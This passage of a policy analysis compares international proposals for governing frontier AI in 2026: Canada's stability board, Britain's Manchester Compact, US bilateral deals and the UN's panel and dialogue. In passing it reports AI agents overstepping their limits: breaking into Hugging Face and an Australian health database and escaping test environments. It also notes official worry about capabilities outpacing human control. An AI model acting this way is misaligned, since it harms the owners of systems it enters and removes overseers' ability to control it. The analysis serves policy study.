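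When a reporter asked Solomon on 23 September whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules on chatbots, and to a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. He described Canada as "advocating alongside our partners", according to the Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026). The more likely explanation for his answer is that there was no detailed plan to discuss, but he may have been tactful, since other governments might resist a board that looked Canadian.

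Solomon had become more insistent by 3 December, when he told a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that something had to be set up "very quickly" (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). His urgency is understandable after the year's incidents. His remark also confirms that more than ten weeks of talks had not yet produced a board.

### How the Financial Stability Board works

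The Financial Stability Board grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors set up in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, so that officials from the main financial centres could discuss risks. The Forum did not prevent the crash of 2008. At a summit in London in April 2009, G20 leaders replaced it with the Board, which had a stronger mandate and included the G20 countries that had been outside the Forum, such as China. The Board's members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators, along with the International Monetary Fund and bodies such as the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. It has a small secretariat in Basel, Switzerland.

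The Board has no founding treaty, and its charter creates no legal obligations. Work on a standard usually begins when G20 leaders request it or members spot a weakness. Officials draft a text, publish it for comment, revise it and adopt it by consensus, and G20 leaders endorse the most important standards. A standard binds banks only when members write it into national law or regulation, and each member's own supervisors enforce it.

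The Board has used this method on AI. On 7 July 2026 Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, opened a public discussion of the Board's draft report on sound practices for adopting AI. Bowman (2026), in *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, said that staff of the Federal Reserve and of the Board's secretariat wanted comments to help them finish the report later in the year as an American contribution to the G20. So American officials do take part in international AI work when the forum is familiar and the result is voluntary. That should encourage Carney, although advice on adopting AI demands little from the companies that build frontier models.

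The Board relies on peer review and publicity to get members to comply. Officials from other countries examine how a member has carried out a standard, the member answers their questions, and the Board publishes the findings. It also tells the G20 which countries are behind. A poor report can embarrass a finance minister, and it can cost money if investors or foreign supervisors start to treat the country's banks as riskier.

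This pressure has limits, even in finance, because a large member can accept a bad review and keep its rules. In a similar review in 2014, the Basel Committee judged the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant" with the agreed standard, partly because they exempted some derivatives trades. The EU kept the exemption. The EU, Britain and the United States also all missed the January 2023 start date for the last of the Basel Committee's post-crisis reforms.

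Carney chaired the Board from 2011 to 2018. Its best-known rule from that period requires the largest banks to carry enough equity and debt for investors, instead of taxpayers, to absorb the losses if a bank fails. G20 leaders asked for proposals in 2013, the Board adopted the standard in 2015, and it began to apply in 2019. This gave Carney reason to think that rival financial centres will accept an expensive rule if their competitors accept it at the same time, and that reaching that point takes patience. Six years is a tolerable wait for a rule about bank debt, but it is a long one for a rule about AI, because companies replace their best models several times a year.

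### How far the analogy holds

When G20 leaders created the Board, its members already had supervisors at home who could demand to see a bank's books and order it to change course, so the Board coordinated existing powers. Governments have far fewer such powers over AI. The main exception is the European Union, whose AI Act places legal duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-known testing bodies in the world, still depends on the companies' goodwill. Burnham "has asked" the companies to be transparent and "is offering" them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

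This gap affects what a technology stability board could do. The Financial Stability Board leaves bank inspections to national supervisors. Its current chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, seems to see AI the same way. *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026) reports that on 30 September he called on governments to step up their testing of frontier models before public launch. If Solomon wants the new board to do the testing itself, it will need specialist staff, secure computers and access to unreleased models, which would make it very different from the Financial Stability Board. If the board leaves the testing to its members, many of them will first have to build their own testing bodies.

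Financial regulators also had a common formula for comparing banks' capital, in use since the late 1980s, so a reviewer could say whether a country had met the standard. AI testers have no equally accepted measure of how dangerous a model is, so a new board would have to help develop the measures as well as get countries to apply them.

The comparison also involves shared losses. By April 2009, governments in America and Europe had spent heavily to rescue banks, and countries that had rescued none were losing trade and jobs. Everyone at the London summit already knew that one country's failures could ruin another.

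Bailey has tried to persuade the G20 of this about AI in advance. In a letter of 31 August 2026, he wrote that the most immediate concern for finance was the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk. *Bank of England Governor Warns AI Represents Threat to the Global Economy* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Bailey also warned that the new models could change the speed and scale of attacks and undermine confidence in markets. He told the G20 that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Bailey's reasoning is sound, but most of the losses he describes have not happened yet.

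There are signs of growing damage. Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, and the number of reports is a poor measure of cost. The Hugging Face breach and the intrusion into Australia's health database crossed borders, but neither forced a government to spend anything close to the cost of a bank rescue.

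AI in 2026 therefore looks more like finance in 1999 than finance in 2009. By 1999 the G7 had seen a crisis damage some countries and feared that the next would spread further, so it created the Forum as a place to share information. A technology stability board founded now would probably begin with similarly modest powers. It could still be worth having, since the Forum gave G20 leaders an existing body to build on within seven months of the collapse of Lehman Brothers. But a government that fears losing control of AI wants to prevent a disaster, and the Forum is a poor precedent for that because it did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

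The analogy with the Financial Stability Board is also weak because frontier AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China. Several of the board's members were home to large international banks and also hosted other countries' banks, so each stood to gain from the others' good supervision and could offer the same in return. Canada has Cohere, which signed the Paris Call, but most possible members of an AI equivalent would be asking for restraint from companies based elsewhere.

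### Carney in Shenzhen

Carney took his case to China, where he met Xi Jinping on 17 November and spoke the next day at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to the Canadian government's official summary of the meeting, the two leaders recognised AI's potential and risks, supported safe and responsible development, and agreed to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) points out that the summary names no coordinating body or timetable.

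So the readout gives no sign that Xi supports a technology stability board, or even that Carney asked him to. Xi gave up nothing by endorsing cooperation in general terms. Canada was also seeking closer economic ties with Beijing to reduce its dependence on the United States, as EconoTimes notes, and a friendly paragraph about AI suited that purpose. Still, Carney raised AI governance directly with Xi, which suggests that he does not consider it a matter for Western allies alone.

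Carney was blunter in his speech, calling the lack of global governance "an enormous risk" and saying it was "past time" to develop frameworks. Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026) lists the dangers he had in mind: economic, biological and democratic ones, and threats to human dignity. He proposed starting by finding ways to monitor AI and sharing the lessons of incidents, according to an Agence France-Presse report that EconoTimes cites. That report does not specify who would organise the work or how countries would take part.

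Monitoring and sharing lessons are much closer to what the Financial Stability Board does than the pre-release testing Solomon described in September. They are also easier to agree on, because a government can describe an incident afterwards without showing anyone an unreleased model, and a company that has already suffered the bad publicity has less to lose. Carney may have chosen the smaller proposal because APEC includes leaders from both the American and the Chinese sides of the technology race. His proposal would give a new board useful work from its first month, but it would not stop a dangerous release.

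### Britain's Manchester Compact

Burnham is trying to get an agreement through an existing forum, the G20, which Britain presides over in 2027. In September he said he would use the year to broker a global deal on AI. He pitched Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, citing Politico) and said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

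Burnham set out the details of the plan on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The AI Security Institute had written to him, warning that AI "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. Its experts told Burnham they were highly uncertain how far this would go. He nevertheless told the committee that the prospect had come "a lot closer in recent months".

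Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should be used for good ends such as medicine and kept from people who would misuse it. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) stresses that the compact is still a proposal, for which Burnham is seeking other governments' support.

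The principle on independent checks may be the strongest. Burnham told MPs that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", much as some bank supervisors keep permanent teams inside the largest banks. Outsiders based there could watch training and internal use, which is where OpenAI's agents went wrong. He called this independent verification, though governments could not use it to check whether other governments were keeping their word.

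Byrne asked him whether the companies would accept any of this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI. Burnham did not claim that they had agreed, but said people in the laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him they were worried about the pace and that governments needed to intervene. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Executives' private support for government action is useful to know about, but the redactions are better evidence of how they behave when openness might help a competitor.

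### What G20 consensus allows

The G20 has no treaty and takes no votes. Its members negotiate a declaration that all of them are supposed to accept, so either the United States or China could insist on removing a sentence. Burnham has admitted that finding rules both accept will not be easy, according to *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a summary of a report in The Economist by the Russian state agency Sputnik. The American position looks harder to change, since the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

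Burnham is choosing his words with Washington in mind. He told MPs that his principles were the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" and credited the word "guardrails" to President Trump. Using Trump's word may help start a discussion, but it will not settle who checks American companies.

In 2019 the G20, including the United States and China, set a precedent by endorsing voluntary AI principles that called for human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. The principles were general enough for every member to sign without changing its policies. Burnham could probably get a similar agreement on human control, which hardly any government would oppose in public. Getting agreement to place independent experts inside laboratories would be much harder, because neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to want foreigners near its most advanced models. The wording on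 misuse could also be difficult, because Burnham spoke of keeping models "in the hands of good actors" and the G20's members, who include Russia, do not agree on who those are.

If the G20 cannot reach full agreement, Burnham, as host, could follow two precedents. At Hamburg in 2017, the leaders' declaration recorded the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, and the other members restated their support for the agreement. At Johannesburg in 2025, the United States stayed away and the summit adopted a declaration over its objections. Doing something similar would mean going ahead without the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report of 4 December, calls his plan a "coalition of the willing". It lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies,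 internal disagreements and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before then. Britain takes over the presidency at the summit, and the leaders meet again in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The standards may prove more useful than the compact, because a government can adopt them at home without waiting for the other members.

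The British and Canadian plans could each supply what the other lacks. The four principles Burnham's office published include no permanent body to follow up on the compact, and no forum is ready to create Carney's board. The G20 created such a body in 2009, at a summit that Britain chaired. The American government supported it then, and the worst financial crisis in decades pushed governments to act.

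Waiting for Manchester would also take almost a year, which is hard to reconcile with Solomon's "very quickly". Canada could start with whichever governments are ready and ask the G20 to take over the board later, as the G20 did with the G7's Forum. The board could then collect incident reports and compare test methods during 2027. But the American government was a founding member of the Forum, and Canada would have to decide whether to start its board without the United States.

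## The American case: national control, trusted partners and bilateral deals

The Trump administration wants each country's government, rather than an international body, to decide how to govern AI. American officials took this view well before the autumn campaign. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. When he addressed the Council again on 23 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, he warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports.

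So the year's incidents did not change the administration's position. But Kratsios was warning about where dialogue might lead, not rejecting dialogue itself. The United States made several agreements on AI in 2026. Most were about trade and supply chains, and one was with China.

### Why Washington rejects global rules

Kratsios made the argument at greatest length in New Delhi in February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks countries abandoned for decades when it could have brought them abundance. He said that policy built around safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He also said that officials use such risks as an excuse to centralise power, and that this makes it more likely that someone will use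 AI for tyranny.

The nuclear comparison is partly right, since safety rules made American reactors slower and more expensive to build. But the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to turn the public against nuclear power. A serious AI accident could turn people against AI too, so anyone who shares Kratsios's hopes for AI has a reason to want strict testing of the most dangerous models.

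His point about established companies is sound for rules that apply to every developer, because a large company can afford lawyers and testers that a start-up can't. It is weaker for rules that cover only frontier models, which most start-ups will never build. Kratsios himself said that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and outside testing would add little to that.

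The worry about tyranny is harder to answer. A body that could decide who may train the most powerful systems would be worth taking over, and some of the governments with seats on it would be dictatorships. None of the leaders' texts proposes a body with that much power, but the September Call raises the possibility of an institution without saying what would limit its power.

American critics of the UN also fear losing influence to China. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe Chinese diplomats as on an "offensive" over AI governance. In a forum where every state has an equal vote, China could win support from countries that want cheap technology and training, then use that support to promote standards that suit Chinese companies. By August, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish China's proposed World AI Cooperation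 Organization, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing for the American think tank the Brookings Institution.

This is a good reason for the United States to take part in the UN's work, because China could lead more easily without it. The administration seems to partly accept this. It sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, to the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. It also signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls noteworthy because the United States had refused to sign the statement at the previous summit, in Paris.

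Trump put the case more bluntly at the General Assembly on 22 September, rejecting "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). Later in the speech he told the UN to stop imposing the agenda of "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump at UN*). That complaint was about the UN in general, but it fits what Kratsios had said in New Delhi, that AI governance should serve the needs of particular people and "so it must be local".

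The best part of the American case is its argument for national control. Decisions about AI affect jobs, free speech and children's lives, and countries have good reasons to make them differently. American voters can remove a president who makes these decisions badly, but not an official of an international agency.

The argument is weaker when the harm crosses a border. Kratsios said that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. Few of those users can vote for the officials who oversee American companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI also appealed to democracy but reached a different conclusion. He told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that democratic governments would have to cooperate on them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of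 security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

### Control at home

Trump often talks as if AI needed no controls, but he also claims broad government power over AI companies. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking companies to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump responded on social media that the threat to human existence was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ. In the same post, he said his administration had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and he singled out Amodei by name. He told the General Assembly that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also called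 the technology "amazing, but we have to be careful", according to Kovac.

Trump had set up a more formal system on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, which Tanner and colleagues describe. Officials use a classified process to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the federal government up to 30 days of access to these models before release, but the order rules out compulsory licences or permits. The Treasury and two security agencies take the lead. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. The government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has separate agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It is unclear whether its tests will form part of the new system.

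Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory controls, his commerce secretary cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The administration has also pressured companies in other ways. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June told officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

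The American government therefore has more practical power over frontier models than all the signatories of the September Call together, and can use it within days. But it has no settled rule for when to use that power, so a company can't tell in advance what will bring an order from Washington. A president could also use the same powers against a company that has annoyed him. Prosecutors usually act after something has gone wrong. Pre-release access is the part of the system best suited to preventing harm, but it depends on the companies' consent. That dependence is also the main weakness of the evaluation promises in the Paris Call.

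### What Washington offers its partners

In New Delhi, Kratsios promoted American AI exports, urging governments to pursue "sovereign AI" by buying the best available technology, much of it American, while their own companies learned to build more. Several US agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, would help developing countries pay for it, and the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers. A National Champions Initiative would bring partner countries' companies into the American supply chain. An industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents was meant to make the agents more secure and give the public confidence in them. American standards could then spread abroad through sales of products that followed them, without any international body.

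The State Department runs a related programme, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. At its second summit, on 25 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg criticised governments that try to control every layer of the technology themselves. He recommended "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also wanted governments to see AI mainly as an opportunity.

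Tanner and colleagues report that the United States and 34 other countries signed the summit's joint statement on AI opportunity, and that ten new partners joined Pax Silica, bringing it to 24 signatories. This support makes it harder to accept Gold's (2026) view, in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, that the administration and its allies are "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. Fewer countries backed the September Call at its launch.

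But the two groups overlap. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June and then signed the September Call. The European Union also joined Pax Silica, and the president of its Commission signed the Call. These governments evidently saw no conflict between buying American technology and wanting controls on it, so joining Pax Silica is weak evidence that they share Trump's view of the risks. Gold is more accurate about safety than about AI policy as a whole.

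The June order also damaged the American offer. In February Kratsios had said of AI infrastructure that American companies "build it; it's yours". That can be true of a data centre or an open model that a country has downloaded, but not of the most capable American models when the developer runs them on its own servers, because Washington can tell the developer to stop serving foreigners. Cameron Kerry, who wrote the summer briefing with Tanner and colleagues, argued on 1 July that the embargo had hurt the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

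### Evian and the idea of an American-led coalition

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, just after the order to Anthropic. In one of their nine declarations, on protecting minors online, they called for age-appropriate AI systems, joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and a move from separate national rules towards a common framework among advanced economies. The United States therefore accepted the principle of shared rules in one field. Protecting children was also first on Kratsios's list of aims for American law.

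The leaders produced much less on frontier models. Tanner and colleagues write that the leaders discussed secure supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information on incidents, but that their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own scheme for advanced AI. The G7 had updated the scheme's reporting framework only a month earlier. The omission suggests that the group can lose interest in its own rules when its largest member prefers other subjects, although the French hosts may have had their own reasons for leaving Hiroshima out.

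The more ambitious proposals came from the companies. At a closed lunch on 17 June with Trump, Macron and other leaders, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Two people familiar with the discussions described them to CNBC, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Altman asked for an international forum on testing. Constantin reports that Canada supported the coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitments.

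Unlike the groups that formed in the autumn, an American-led coalition would have included the government with the most power over frontier developers, and Trump could have presented it as American leadership. The companies also stood to gain, because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than a dozen and they could expect a sympathetic hearing from a coalition led by Washington. The anonymous accounts do not include Trump's reply. Three months later he was denouncing a "globalist scheme" at the UN, which is compatible with a coalition under American control but hardly suggests that he was building one.

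Canada's support is consistent with Carney's concern that month about depending on a few powerful systems, since a seat in a US-led coalition would have given Canada some influence over them. He may have proposed the technology stability board instead because he was disappointed with Washington, but his years at the Financial Stability Board would explain the choice equally well.

### Hassabis's standards body

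Hassabis returned to the subject on 14 July with a detailed plan, published on X. He wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, was probably "only a few short years away" and that the world was not ready. He wanted the United States to create an AI standards body funded by AI companies. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the body would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous.

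His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. It inspects and fines the firms, and can expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. This arrangement lets FINRA pay salaries that attract people from the industry. That would matter even more in AI, where few people outside the companies know how to test the best models.

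FINRA's strength comes from federal law, which in practice forces any firm that sells securities to the public to join. Hassabis's body would need similar backing from Congress, or a developer that disliked a decision could leave. Even then, it might face legal problems. In 2024, at an early stage of a case, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a brokerage until the Commission had reviewed the decision. The judges were concerned about a private organisation using government power without enough supervision, and a private body that could block a new AI model would raise the same concern.

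However, the plan addresses a problem that the two leaders' texts avoid. Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, which forbids rivals to restrict output together. A regulator acting under a statute could arrange a slowdown lawfully, which makes the plan more useful than a general promise to act responsibly, at least for American companies.

Funding from the companies is a risk, because a body that depends on the largest developers may write rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. Kratsios said safety policy does this, so the administration's argument counts against an American regulator as well as a foreign one. The plan also conflicts with the June executive order, which keeps pre-release access voluntary. Other countries would still depend on decisions made under American law unless the United States gave them a part in making the rules.

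### The deal with China on incidents

By the autumn the administration had made one agreement on safety, a narrow deal with China on AI incidents that the Center on International Cooperation mentioned on 8 October. It probably came out of talks between Trump and Xi Jinping. Roytburg reported on 23 September that the two were to meet in New York within days and were expected to discuss AI.

An agreement on incidents can help two governments warn each other and avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, for example, a quick explanation from Washington might prevent retaliation. Because it would cover only incidents, the agreement would not require either country to slow development or let foreign experts test a model.

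A Cold War precedent for a bilateral deal on AI is the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea between the United States and the Soviet Union, which set rules for how their warships should signal and manoeuvre near one another. Neither side gave up any ships, and the two met regularly to review incidents that had alarmed them. It helped that a captain could see a dangerous manoeuvre by the other side. A foreign government may never see an AI agent escape from a company's test environment, so a deal on AI depends much more on each side admitting its own failures. Both have reasons not to, since an honest report could reveal to a rival what a new model can do and where its developer's security is weak.

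Even so, the deal shows that competition with China need not prevent all cooperation. It suits the administration because it involves no international staff and gives no third country a vote. It is also hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax, since governments do not usually negotiate with their main rival about accident risks they consider unreal. Other countries gain less from the deal. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly on 22 September that the countries leading in AI must share information about new safety risks, according to Xinhua. Under a bilateral channel, Washington and Beijing would share that information only with each other, so Australia would not have been warned about the OpenAI agent in its health database.

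### The objections and the American replies

Critics of the American approach say that racing makes AI more dangerous for everyone, including the winner. A developer that skips three months of testing may pull ahead of its rivals and keep the profits, but if it loses control of a model, people everywhere could be harmed. Its lead also gives rivals a reason to skip the same tests. If they all do, none has an advantage and every country faces more risk. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, told the Security Council that this was a threat "none can contain alone", BNN Bloomberg reported.

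Trump usually replies that the warnings are false. Kovac reports that he told the UN they came from "the very same people" who had predicted disaster from global warming. The comparison is poor because global warming is real, and even a failed climate forecast would not be evidence about whether AI agents escape from their tests. OpenAI has published a detailed account of agents doing so.

His other reply, which Kovac summarises as a belief that whoever masters the technology first wins, deserves more attention. A slowdown that bound only American companies would let Chinese developers catch up, and other countries would find it hard to check whether China had stopped too. The leaders who signed the September Call have no answer to this yet. But Trump also told the UN that America was ahead of China "by a lot", and the Scientific Panel's figures support him on computing power. They show the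 United States with about 75% of the total in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China with about 15%, according to Tanner and colleagues. A country with a large lead can give up some of it to develop AI more cautiously.

The argument about China is also strongest against a long pause. It does little to justify isolating test environments poorly or refusing to let outside experts examine a model, because proper isolation and outside review need not take long. Amodei asked for both independent evaluators and a slower pace, and Trump could accept the evaluators without agreeing to slow down.

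Allies have a different complaint, which is that American decisions affect them but they get no say in those decisions. Kratsios and Helberg would answer that an ally can buy American technology, develop its own companies and pass its own laws. That addresses a country's worry about being left behind, but it doesn't help a government that wants to influence how an American company trains its next model.

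Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent heard from allies at the Paris talks on 9 November, although the United States signed nothing there. His department has a larger role in AI policy than its name suggests. The June executive order made the Treasury one of the lead agencies on pre-release access to frontier models, and told it to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate the repair of software flaws. If Washington ever decides to share what it learns from either with its allies, the Treasury will probably have to arrange it.

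## The case for the United Nations

Most of the UN's 193 members neither host a frontier AI company nor belong to an American partnership, so they have very little say over how those companies train and test their models. Supporters of the UN argue that these countries should help write the rules because they bear the risks of AI like everyone else, and that only the UN gives them all a seat. António Guterres, the secretary-general, made this argument in Shanghai in July, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies", according to UN News (2026).

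The claim about risk is the easiest to defend. AI agents have already broken into systems abroad, and poor countries are the least prepared for such attacks. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

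Wider participation in writing the rules can improve safety tests, including for rich countries. Being at risk is not by itself enough reason to include a country, since a rich country could write good rules that protect everybody. But people who write safety tests tend to look for problems they already know about. Models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's description of a November brief from the UN's Scientific Panel. A test in English cannot show whether a model's safeguards also hold in Haitian Creole, and an attacker anywhere can use a translation tool to exploit the gap.

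The Panel's preliminary assessment found that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, had no meaningful role in the main international discussions of AI governance. Small states have been asking for a role. In September Geoffrey Hanley, then acting prime minister of St Kitts and Nevis, called for developing countries, and small island states in particular, to help shape AI (ZIZ Broadcasting Corporation, *Hanley Urges Voice for Small States in AI Future*, 2026). The September Call is open to any leader, but its sponsors wrote the text before most governments saw it. Gill said that 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by 20 November, which leaves about 160 UN members that had not.

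In the General Assembly's debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, which shows how widely governments now care about the subject. (Gill later gave the figure as 135 leaders, up from three in 2017.) But the number is a poor guide to support for UN rules, because it includes Donald Trump's speech rejecting a "globalist scheme".

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a recurring dialogue, come from the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted at a summit in September 2024. In the speech published as UNDG's *Great Power, Greater Responsibility*, Guterres called the Compact the first universal agreement on governing AI. The General Assembly settled the details of both bodies in August 2025.

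The Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may come from the same country, so neither American nor Chinese scientists can dominate it. Guterres proposed the members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel publishes a yearly report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. Islands Business' *AI governance redefined to make human oversight count* explains that this work is meant to give governments a shared baseline of evidence, whatever their own expertise.

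All UN members can attend the Global Dialogue, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. The ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the first one. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and Gill's office form its joint secretariat, and their heads appeared together at the opening session, which is transcribed in the UN's *Setting the Scene*. Governments use the meeting to compare policies and hear the Panel's findings. It ends with a non-binding summary by the co-chairs.

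Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make rules, and the General Assembly kept military AI out of both mandates. The Panel's members may describe what the evidence implies for policy but not prescribe policy, and they have no right to examine a company's models or records. Delegates at the Dialogue do not negotiate a treaty, as GDN Online noted when the first Dialogue opened.

These limits made the two bodies easier to create, since a government could vote for them without accepting any control over its companies. The bodies are modest, so supporters of the UN are defending both the institutions that exist and a stronger system that might grow out of them.

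The Panel has already produced useful work. It warned in its first report, in June 2026, that AI might do catastrophic damage with or without a malicious person behind it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. It published a brief on AI agents on 21 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach and two days before the Security Council met. Diplomats who had never read a technical report could start from an account that experts from many countries had approved.

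But the Panel could investigate only what others were willing to reveal. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the Panel could not have demanded the agents' messages, and there might have been no brief.

### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July, just before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. Guterres opened it by saying that companies were running an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He also wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them.

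A speaker at the UN's *Thematic discussion 3* put attendance at 170 countries, according to a machine-made transcript. For 111 of them, Guterres later said, it was the first time they had joined a discussion of AI anywhere. He probably meant that they had been absent from the specialised meetings. His statement can't be literally true, since the General Assembly had adopted resolutions on AI in 2024.

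Much of the second day was about interoperability, which means letting countries keep different rules while making their test results and safety documents usable elsewhere. A facilitator compared it to a travel adapter, which lets a laptop work in countries with different sockets. Gill warned that without interoperability, companies could move to places with weak oversight, and poorer states would have to copy foreign rules that did not suit them.

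Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys gave an example of why this is hard. Infosys had tried to use AI to match requirements across different rulebooks. In an international technical standard, "transparency" meant that a model's outputs should be explainable, but in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping evidence such as system logs, so a company could satisfy one and fail the other. An agreement that only commits every country to transparency would not solve this problem.

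Japan's delegate reported that officials had compared the G7's Hiroshima code with a framework for advanced AI from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and found far more similarities than gaps. Rules written by a small group of countries can therefore reach others through this kind of comparison, and the UN is a convenient place to do it.

Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired the discussion, made the most practical proposal. She wanted countries to work on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and ways of testing models in several languages before the 2027 Dialogue. They could later recognise one another's tests and audits. She connected this work to the question of who holds power over AI. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, so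 a few countries largely decide which risks get measured. Her proposals are less exciting than a new world agency, but officials could start on them without American or Chinese permission.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

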